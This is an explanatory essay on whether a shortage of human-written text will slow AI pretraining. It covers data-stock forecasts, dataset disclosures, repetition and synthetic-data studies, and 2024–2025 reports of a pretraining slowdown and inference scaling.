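Beam's dataset shows which kinds of text are in short supply. On average, Reflection used its code 2.3 times and its scientific and technical text 2.1 times, partly to make the data last for the whole run. But it used only 71% as many tokens of non-English web text as it had. Reflection had text to spare, but not enough of the kinds that help most with programming and mathematics. This is consistent with the most useful text running short long before the total runs out, which the forecast doesn't represent. A developer that has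 used all the good code may not keep adding worse text until it has used the whole web.

The other explanation is that developers now gain more from spending on later stages of training. Beam's pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips. Its main reinforcement learning run took four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, or roughly 1.7 times as much chip time. If pretraining gets a smaller share of the budget, its datasets will grow more slowly even when text is plentiful.

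The open developers also probably didn't have enough computation to need more text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 10^25 operations. For that much computation, the Chinchilla rule, D = √(20C/6), gives about 5.7 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used almost six times as many. Models that activate only some of their parameters probably need more tokens than the rule suggests, but a lack of text still doesn't seem to have held DeepSeek back. Villalobos and colleagues expect text to run out at 5 × 10^28 operations, about 5,000 times DeepSeek's figure.

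The two explanations are compatible. If the remaining text is worse, another dollar spent on pretraining improves a model less, which makes reinforcement learning more attractive. The disclosed figures show that the forecast's projection of dataset growth has been wrong for open models since 2025, but not how much of the slowdown comes from each cause. If datasets keep growing this slowly, developers will take longer than expected to use up the stock, even if a shortage of good text is causing the slow growth.

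### The missing figures from closed laboratories

The companies with the most computation, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish token counts for their leading models. A partial exception is gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI disclosed that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and training typically achieves only part of that, say 40%. The model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, which gives:

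C ≈ 2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

D ≈ C / (6 × 5.1 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^14 tokens

On these assumptions, OpenAI trained a fairly small model on about 200 trillion tokens in 2025, more than five times the trend. But each assumption is uncertain. If OpenAI used 16-bit arithmetic, its chips were half as fast and the estimate falls to 100 trillion. If it also achieved only 21% of its chips' theoretical speed, as Reflection did, the estimate falls to about 52 trillion. Many developers also save memory by repeating some calculations, which takes about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. If OpenAI did the same, the estimate falls to 39 trillion, close to the disclosed figure for Qwen3.

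So the estimate ranges from about 40 trillion to 200 trillion, and an unknown part of that would be repeated or synthetic text. Open models may therefore be a poor guide to the leading laboratories, but the estimate can't show whether those laboratories are running out of human text.

### Publishers close their sites

Some text on the web is no longer available for training. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that download pages automatically, to stay away. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who audit training data, examined about 14,000 web domains whose text is in common datasets. Within a year, such requests came to cover about 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and about 28% of the tokens from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45%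 of C4.

These losses are modest in quantity. At the trend's growth rate, losing 5% of the stock brings its exhaustion forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% by about eight months. The 28% figure is more worrying because the best sources are the hardest to replace. Because archives keep older copies of pages, restrictions mostly affect new text and could leave models short of recent information without reducing the total much. A robots.txt file doesn't block a crawler, and how much text developers lose depends on whether they comply and what they pay to license.

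A developer limited to text it was clearly free to use would have far less. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. At four bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of Llama 3's dataset.

### Private text, images and video

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much text lies outside the public web. They put Facebook's posts and comments at about 100 trillion tokens, and text on all closed platforms together at very roughly 760 trillion. Messaging apps may hold another 1,000 trillion. With all of it, developers would run out of text about a year and a half later. They doubt this will happen, because it would seriously violate users' privacy, much of the text is low quality, and competing companies own different parts of it. Meta could in principle train on Facebook's share, but its competitors couldn't.

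Villalobos and colleagues assume that one image carries as much information as about 30 text tokens, a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred. That puts the world's photographs at about 300 trillion tokens. They count each second of video as one image and get 1,350 trillion tokens for all video, which they consider too little to change their conclusion.

The paper's assumptions give a larger figure for video than the one it reports. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 9.5 × 10^11 seconds a year. At 30 tokens per second, ten years of uploads make about 280 trillion tokens, compared with 100 trillion in the paper. Dividing by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic, as the paper does, gives about 4,000 trillion tokens for all video. If video were as useful as text, the larger total would postpone exhaustion by about two and a half years instead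 of one and a half.

Whether image and video data is as useful as text matters more than exactly how much of it exists. Kimi K2.5, a later version of Kimi K2, was first trained on a mixture of text and images. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), further training on text alone was enough to bring out the model's ability to reason about images, and worked better than adding human-written examples of visual reasoning. So what a model learns from text can carry over to images. To make up for a shortage of text, learning would have to carry over in the other direction, so that training on video would make a model better at law or programming.

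### Why the forecasters expect progress to continue

Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the shortage of text, mainly through synthetic data, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from the same text, so they don't predict that AI will plateau when the text runs out. They cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 every year (range 1.3 to 6), but nobody knows how much of that reduction comes from using less data.

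Developers could also make models bigger without adding text. This shrinks only the model-size term of the Chinchilla formula, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, bigger models could bring the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in computation with unlimited text. This would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Progress would continue, ever more slowly, for another three to six years, and then pretraining on human text would plateau.

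Their optimism therefore depends on new methods. They reason that companies have spent far more on chips than on data, and that a shortage would lead them to invest heavily in alternatives. That is plausible, but they describe this part of their argument as mostly qualitative and give no calculation for it comparable to the one for the stock of text.

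## Getting more from limited text by repetition and synthetic data, 2023 to 2026

Some of the methods that Villalobos and colleagues count on would get more out of the text developers already have. The need for them is growing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining computation grows fourfold. Since 2023, researchers have measured the gains from training on the same text repeatedly, changing the training method, and having models write more text.

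### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens and varied how often the text was repeated. With the amount of computation fixed, up to four epochs, or passes through the whole dataset, gave almost the same loss as training on new text throughout. They then fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated dataset is worth:

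D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- D′ is the equivalent amount of new text.
- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repeats, so four epochs means R = 3.
- R* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the idea behind the formula as a sum in which each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. With R* = 15, the drop is about 6% per pass.

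| Epochs | Value of all passes, in datasets of new text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0 |

Training for forty epochs takes ten times as much computation as training for four, but is only as useful as having four times as much text. No number of epochs is more useful than having 16 times as much text as the original dataset. If demand for text grows as fast as Villalobos and colleagues forecast, a fourfold gain from repetition, about what they assumed, would cover a year and a half of growth, and a sixteenfold gain would cover a little over three years.

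In this formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and, as Kim and colleagues point out, excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with limited text but unlimited computation. They first tried the standard approach of using more epochs and bigger models on 200 million tokens of web text. As they added epochs, the loss of a model with 300 million parameters fell and then rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even though they tuned the number of epochs for each size. The best loss they got this way was about 3.75.

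They then increased the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every training step. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up, so weight decay favours patterns that recur over details of single documents. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best value for Kim and colleagues' two largest models was 3.2, or about 30 times the usual. With weight decay tuned for each size, bigger models were always better, and the loss followed this formula, where N is the number of parameters in billions:

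L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Doubling the model's size roughly halves its distance from the floor of 3.43. The model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of that floor, so making a single model bigger can bring only a small further improvement.

Kim and colleagues reached a lower loss with an ensemble. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different text order, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to get below 3.43. As the number of models grows, the loss approaches an estimated 3.27, if each model trains longer and with less weight decay than would be best for it alone. A possible explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), is that the data often contain several clues to the right answer, and a single model tends to rely on one of them, while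 models trained separately rely on different ones.

Finally, they combined the two methods by estimating the loss for an unlimited number of unlimitedly large models.

| Recipe | Lowest loss (estimated) | Typical probability of the right token | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 2.4% | 200 million tokens |
| One ever-larger model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 3.2% | 2.29 times as much |
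| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | 3.8% | not reported |
| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 | 4.2% | 5.17 times as much |

The standard recipe already repeats its text, so the factor of 5.17 comes on top of the gain from repetition. Much of that factor doesn't depend on extrapolating to infinity, since an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues also trained a single small model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

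They also tested the method on a more realistic task, giving Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model with about 3 billion parameters, further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks. A single model trained on all 73 billion available tokens, with the settings from an earlier study, averaged 39.2%. Some of the gain came from better settings, since updating the parameters after smaller batches of text was enough to raise a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

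### From millions of tokens to trillions

Llama 3's dataset was 75,000 times larger than the one in Kim and colleagues' main experiments. To find out whether the fivefold advantage would last with more text, they repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve of loss against the amount of text for each recipe. The curves fell at nearly the same rate towards nearly the same floor, which would mean that the advantage holds however much text is used.

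But each curve is fitted to four points, and for the combined recipe, each point is itself an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. To reach the size of Llama 3's dataset, the curves would have to hold over a further, more than 9,000-fold increase in data. At that scale, a fivefold saving in text would lower the loss by only about 0.04. That is less than the uncertainty in the three curves' fitted floors, which range from 1.89 to 1.96.

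The experiments also gave the models far less text for their size than developers do. The largest had one token for every seven parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 20 tokens for every parameter. A model with so little text for its size can easily memorise it, so weight decay has a lot of overfitting to prevent. Current models are much less prone to overfitting. Beam, for example, was trained on each token only 1.7 times on average.

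A model trained on the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the web would need 700 trillion parameters to have the same ratio of parameters to tokens. Training it for eight epochs would require about 3 × 10^30 operations, about 70 times the compute that Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to have when the text runs out. Developers could use some of the same methods on smaller models, but we can't tell from Kim and colleagues' figures how much they would gain.

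Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 makes models worse when they see each token only once. With 250 million unique tokens, 1.0 should outperform 0.1 only when the computation budget exceeds about 3.2 × 10^18 operations, which is enough for several epochs.

### Larger models tolerate less repetition

Lovelace and colleagues added a term for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. The simplest version is:

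L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms treat repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is the damage from repetition, which grows with the number of repeats, R, and the number of parameters, N, and shrinks as the number of unique tokens, U, increases. P is a constant that depends on the training method. Each extra epoch reduces the third term by less than the one before, while the damage grows steadily, so at some point another epoch does more harm than good. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the best number of epochs:

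1 + R = (β × B × U^(1−β) / (P × N))^(1/(1+β))

With Chinchilla's β of 0.28, a model ten times as large should train for about a sixth as many epochs on the same text. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts the constant P by about 70%. If the other constants stay the same, this reduction allows about two and a half times as many epochs.

Lovelace and colleagues tested a more detailed version of the formula by training the models that different formulas predicted would be best. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, Muennighoff and colleagues' law gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues' formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Lovelace and colleagues traced the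 difference to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had borrowed from Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs. When they refitted the constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, the older law also gave larger models and fewer epochs.

A fitted formula can misjudge the value of repetition, so Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it more directly. For each model trained on repeated text, they looked up how much new text gave a model of the same size the same loss. On its second pass, a token was worth between 87% and 102% of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens then fell to half that of new ones after about this many epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, including repeats:

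R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues' formula implies about 25. Some of the difference may come from the training method, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

Their experiments also explain why earlier studies disagreed about model size. When they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 for web text. Once developers have used all the available text, they can no longer increase it with model size, so larger models will be able to make less use of repetition.

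Code is especially sensitive to repetition. Chai and Xiong kept unique text in proportion to model size and found that about three epochs were best for code and twelve were worse than one. On ordinary web text, twelve were still better than one. Repetition may therefore help Beam's developers least with code, which they were already short of.

Repeating each portion of the text many times in a row did far more damage than repeatedly going through the whole dataset. With heavy repetition, cutting the text into different tokens on each pass reduced the damage. For a model with 45 million parameters, going from 4 to 16 epochs raised the loss by 0.218 bits per byte with the usual tokens, but by only 0.054 when the tokens varied.

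### What diffusion models gain from repeated text

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested whether diffusion language models get more from repeated text than autoregressive ones, and found that diffusion models perform better when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. An autoregressive model always predicts the next token, while a diffusion model learns by filling in tokens hidden at random. Different tokens are hidden each time, so every pass through the same text gives the diffusion model a new prediction task.

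Xu and colleagues reproduced this result with 100 million tokens, then showed that weight decay explains most of it. With the usual setting of 0.1, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for an autoregressive model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the autoregressive model's was 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so we can't tell from this small difference which model is better. But the diffusion model's original advantage was largely due to overfitting in the autoregressive model, so it isn't good evidence that autoregressive models waste text.

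Hiding some tokens still helps a little when models are trained with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models this way on both normal text and copies with some tokens hidden. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

### How high the ceiling is

These studies all imply that a fixed amount of text can lower the loss only so far. They differ on where the limit is and what happens when a developer tries to go past it.

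Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula in which a model can be too big for its text even with unlimited training:

L = E + (L_0 − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

L_0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, E is the loss floor, N is the model size, T is the number of training tokens including repeats, and U is the number of unique tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. With unlimited training, b/T^β goes to zero. As the model grows, a/N^α falls and c × N^γ/U^δ rises, so loss is lowest at a particular model size, which increases with the amount of unique text. Bryant and Liu fitted this formula and five earlier ones to nine sets of training runs and tested them on runs they had held back. Their formula had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 comparisons.

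Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that bigger models kept improving with tuned weight decay. Bryant and Liu note that their own constants apply only to a given training method, so both results can be right. A well-tuned method seems to make loss level off instead of rising, but it doesn't remove the lower limit on loss.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) kept the form of Muennighoff and colleagues' law but let R* depend on the size of the model and the amount of text. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, the paper's constants imply that unlimited repetition makes a dataset worth about as much as new text five times its size for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 1.6 times its size for a model with 70 billion. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 600 million parameters.

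Chai and Xiong disagree with part of this law. Qin and colleagues infer that repetition is worth less when there is more text per parameter, but Chai and Xiong measured the opposite. They explain that when the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the equivalent amount of text. Laws of this form also can't describe a model that ends up worse than it would have been after a single epoch, which happened in about a quarter of the runs where they could make the comparison.

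In Chai and Xiong's own experiments, which fixed the amount of unique text and let model size grow, loss was lowest after between five and six epochs. At that point, repeated tokens were worth about half as much as new ones, so the full training run was equivalent to one epoch on a little over three times as much unique text.

The estimates for repetition alone therefore range from less than 2 to 16 datasets, and the lowest comes from extrapolating to large models. At the forecast rate of growth, a threefold gain covers about 15 months. Kim and colleagues' combined recipe would cover nearly two more years if its fivefold gain held at full scale. These methods could delay the effects of a text shortage by a few years.

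### Model collapse

Developers can also use a model to write new training text, but this can go wrong if each model learns only from the output of the one before. A simplified example shows how:

1. A model trains on 1,000 sentences written by people, one of which mentions a rare bird.
2. The model writes 1,000 new sentences. Suppose it has learned the frequencies perfectly and mentions the bird once in 1,000 sentences on average. There is still a 37% chance that none of the new sentences mentions it.
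3. A second model trains only on the new sentences. If the bird is missing, the second model never learns about it, and neither does any later model. If the bird happens to appear three times, the second model treats it as three times as common as it really is.
4. The second model writes 1,000 sentences for a third, and so on. After ten rounds, there is an 84% chance that the bird has disappeared.

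The same thing happens to every rare word, fact and style, so the text becomes less and less varied. Real models also make errors, which models trained on their output learn as if they were facts. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this process, known as model collapse, in language models and other generative models.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse depends on throwing away the original data. If developers keep the human text and add each model's output to it, the errors stay limited. Suppose that each model only has to estimate an average, and that using one batch of data gives an error with variance v. If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds another v, and the variance after t generations is t × v. If developers keep all the batches, the newest makes up only 1/t of the data, so it adds v/t². The total is then:

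v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65 × v

After ten generations, the variance is 10v if developers replace the data and about 1.55v if they keep it. Developers have archives of human text and no reason to delete them, so a careful developer is unlikely to suffer a full collapse. New web pages contain more and more text written by models, and a milder risk is that developers may collect it without knowing.

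In this example, though, the synthetic data never helps, because even when developers keep all the data, the variance is higher than with the human data alone. Kim and colleagues also point out that Gerstgrasser and colleagues' comparisons held neither computation nor the amount of data equal. Avoiding collapse makes synthetic text safer to use, but developers also need evidence that it improves models.

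Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, used it to generate more text, and then trained a new model of the same size on both the web text and the generated text. The first model had a loss of 3.57, and the second had a loss of about 3.43, which matches the estimated minimum for a single model of any size trained only on the web text. They suggest that the second model effectively combines what the first learned with what it learns itself, much like a small ensemble.

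### Rephrased web pages

A more common method is to have a model rewrite existing documents, for instance by turning a web page into questions and answers. Because each output is based on a human document, it is less likely to drift towards whatever the model writes most often. Maini and colleagues (2024) found that adding rephrased documents made pretraining about three times faster. Kang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of synthetic text. According to Qin and colleagues' summary, they found that a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training five to ten times faster.

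A model trained on rephrased text that reaches a given loss with a fifth of the training could still level off at the same loss as one trained only on human text. The argument for a plateau therefore depends on how far rephrasing can lower the loss when the supply of original text is fixed.

Qin and colleagues tested this by having SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, write up to 16 versions of each document as questions and answers, maths problems, encyclopedia-style text or tables. They then fitted the same kind of law as they had for repetition. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, their constants give these limits:

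| Parameters | Most that repetition makes a dataset worth | Most that rephrasing makes it worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 15 datasets | 36 datasets |
| 100 million | 9 | 8 |
| 600 million | 5 | 1.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 2.5 | 1.03 |

Rephrasing helped the smallest models most, and the law predicts almost no benefit at 7 billion parameters. Models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks, whichever method had produced their training text, so the improvements in loss weren't just a matter of style.

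But the experiment used only one rephrasing model, the small SmolLM2. A larger model might learn little from SmolLM2's versions and more from those of a stronger model, so the extrapolation is weak evidence about what a leading laboratory could achieve. Qin and colleagues also didn't count the computation SmolLM2 needed to write the text, so they understate how much computation rephrasing takes.

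Developers of much larger models have decided that synthetic text is worth paying for. Nearly half of Trinity Large's training text, for example, was synthetic, so a large model can train on such a mixture without collapsing. Measuring how much the synthetic text helped would require a second model trained in the same way without it.

### Where new information comes from

If a model writes its own training text, it is hard to see how the text could teach it anything. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this precise. Let W be the facts about the world, X the human text, and Y any text that a computer produces from X alone. Then:

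I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

I(W; X) is the amount of information X carries about W. Under the data processing inequality, rewriting, filtering or retraining can't increase it. Kim and colleagues mention this inequality as a reason to expect that a model can't do better than the model that wrote its training text.

Their second model did better because the first hadn't learned everything it could from the human text. The inequality limits a model to the information in the text, and an ordinary model falls well short of that limit. On the same 200 million tokens, better training lowered the estimated floor from 3.75 to 3.17 without adding any information. Synthetic text can help in the same way, by using more computation to extract information already in the human text, until the model has extracted all of it.

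Rephrasing can also add information from outside the dataset. SmolLM2 had trained on other text, so its version of a document could include a fact or explanation missing from the original. This information is new to the model being trained, but if a leading developer has already used all the available human text, rephrasing adds something new only if the rephrasing model has learned from another source.

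Mathematics and programming are different, because useful training text can be derived from information the model already has. The rules of arithmetic determine the answer to every multiplication, but a model that has seen the rules may still be bad at multiplying. A program can generate millions of worked examples, and training on them can improve the model even though they all follow from the rules. The same applies to proofs and code, if an automatic check can discard the wrong ones.

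Facts about the world don't follow from rules in this way. Synthetic text can't supply a birthday that the human text never mentions, or the result of an experiment nobody has done, unless existing knowledge already implies it. To learn such things, a model needs new observations from people, instruments or its own actions.

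## Reports of a slowdown in pretraining, late 2024 to 2025

In late 2024, the plateau debate turned from forecasts about the supply of text to the performance of particular models. Three news organisations reported that the latest models had improved less than their developers had hoped, partly because good training data was scarce. OpenAI then released a much larger model, GPT-4.5, to a lukewarm reception. Its successor, GPT-5, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5.

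### The reports of November 2024

The Information, a technology news site, published the first report, about an unreleased OpenAI model code-named Orion. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), OpenAI had created a team to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short. Within days, Reuters published *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), and Bloomberg published a story that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*.

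| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Orion improved on earlier models by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 | Unnamed OpenAI employees, in The Information |
| Orion did badly on unfamiliar coding questions, partly for lack of code to train on | Two unnamed people, in Bloomberg |
| A new version of Google's Gemini fell short of the company's expectations | Three unnamed people, in Bloomberg |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus improved by less than its size and cost warranted | One unnamed person, in Bloomberg |
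| Gains from scaling up pretraining have plateaued | Ilya Sutskever, in Reuters |

None of these claims came with a test score or the amount of computation used to train the model. The unnamed sources mostly compared the models with the companies' own hopes, so readers couldn't tell whether progress had slowed or the hopes had been too high. Google said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. Sutskever spoke on the record, but Reuters quoted no figures from him, and his new company, Safe Superintelligence, was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining.

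Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast that week that scaling laws are "empirical regularities", not laws of the universe. He said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain, and that a shortage of data was one of the things that could derail progress.

### "Peak data"

In December 2024, Sutskever said at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", because computation keeps growing and data does not (transcript, *Pre training Is Dead*). He argued that there is only one internet and compared its text to a fossil fuel. But he was not predicting a ceiling on AI. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he expected agents and synthetic data to come next. He also thought that existing data could take AI further, according to a press report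 reposted by Low (2024).

Sutskever's argument rests on the size of the web, and the disclosed datasets fit it only loosely. The largest open dataset listed earlier dates from 2025, after he said data had peaked.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, it used about ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4. No single cluster of chips was big enough to train the model, so OpenAI had to spread the work over several, its chief system architect said in an interview quoted in the online notes *GPT 4.5*. The model cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o.

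Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the release of GPT-4.5 as "widely seen as disappointing". Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

But users were comparing GPT-4.5 with what they remembered of GPT-4's arrival, and GPT-4 had taken about a hundred times as much computation as GPT-3. With the published Chinchilla constants, a hundredfold increase removes about half of the loss above the floor. The further tenfold increase to GPT-4.5 removes about 30% of what remains, or 15% of the original amount. The formula predicts that loss would fall less than a third as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A smaller jump in ability is roughly what a developer relying on the formula should have expected, although loss is only a loose guide to ability.

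*Pre-training isn't dead* tests this on benchmarks. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Better training methods can explain little of the difference between models released so close together, so comparing their scores shows how much extra pretraining computation helps. Extrapolating this trend from GPT-4 predicts scores about the same as GPT-4.5's actual scores, or slightly lower.

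This is better evidence than the anonymous accounts, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 almost two years after GPT-4. If methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Villalobos and colleagues cite, GPT-4.5 should have performed as if it had nearly 60 times GPT-4's computation instead of ten. Matching a trend based on computation alone would then be a mild disappointment. But the range for that rate is wide, and at its lower end of 1.3 a year, the correction for better methods almost disappears.

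### GPT-5 and the shortage of chips

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first model in the series to use less training computation than its predecessor. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI published no figure, and it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total computation for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

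Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found post-training cheaper to scale than pretraining. Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's example, a developer could reduce pretraining from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on such a large model take more time and chips, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

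Chips were scarce too. To continue the trend of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. You estimates that this would have occupied at least 200,000 chips for months, when OpenAI had about 500,000 and needed many to serve its users. Making models a hundred times larger every two years requires expanding capacity tenfold every year, which he considers unrealistic.

OpenAI didn't try a larger pretraining run for GPT-5, so the model is weak evidence that such runs had stopped working, but good evidence that in 2025 additional money was better spent on something other than pretraining. xAI's Grok 4 is harder for supporters of scaling to explain. It had more pretraining than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers blame xAI's methods rather than the limits of scale.

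### Accuracy and the logarithm of computation

OpenAI had introduced the new approach in September 2024, before the reports of a slowdown, with a model called o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning, notice its mistakes and try other approaches. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

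The announcement included two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and one against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, worked out the scales from the spacing. According to Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute grew by a factor of 100. In that range, the line is approximately:

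accuracy ≈ 20% + 30% × log₁₀(C/C₀)

C is the inference compute per problem, and C₀ is the amount that gives 20% accuracy. The line for reinforcement learning compute is about half as steep, so the same improvement requires about twice as many tenfold increases.

| Accuracy | Inference compute needed | Reinforcement learning compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 35% | 3.2 times as much | 10 times as much |
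| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 65% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

The last figure goes beyond the o1 graph, which covers only a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord checked it against a later OpenAI graph that includes o1's successor, o3. On that graph, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, a similar slope.

Each 15-point gain on such a graph takes about three times as much inference compute as the one before, although the straight line looks like steady progress. The line must eventually bend, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. OpenAI's other AIME results show how quickly the compute required can rise near the top. Majority voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and reaching 93% took 1,000 attempts and a second model to rank them.

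The shape of the curve isn't special to reasoning models. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that running a model repeatedly and keeping any answer that passes a check produces a similar curve. He guesses that o1 does better but says the published graph can't show it.

### Ord's argument that the gains are costly

A developer pays only once for training that improves a model for every user, but when the improvement comes from longer answers, someone pays for it each time. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) estimated how much each contributed to the gains of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, by comparing it with an earlier version that he assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the earlier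 model fell. He attributed this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

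On MATH, answers became up to 30 times longer. The split is a better guide to who pays for the gain than to what caused it, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of long answers. Whether such training also gives models new abilities is a separate dispute.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning has been cheap only because developers started with so little of it. The total cost of training shows this, if pretraining counts as 1:

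| Reinforcement learning | Total | Growth in the total from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
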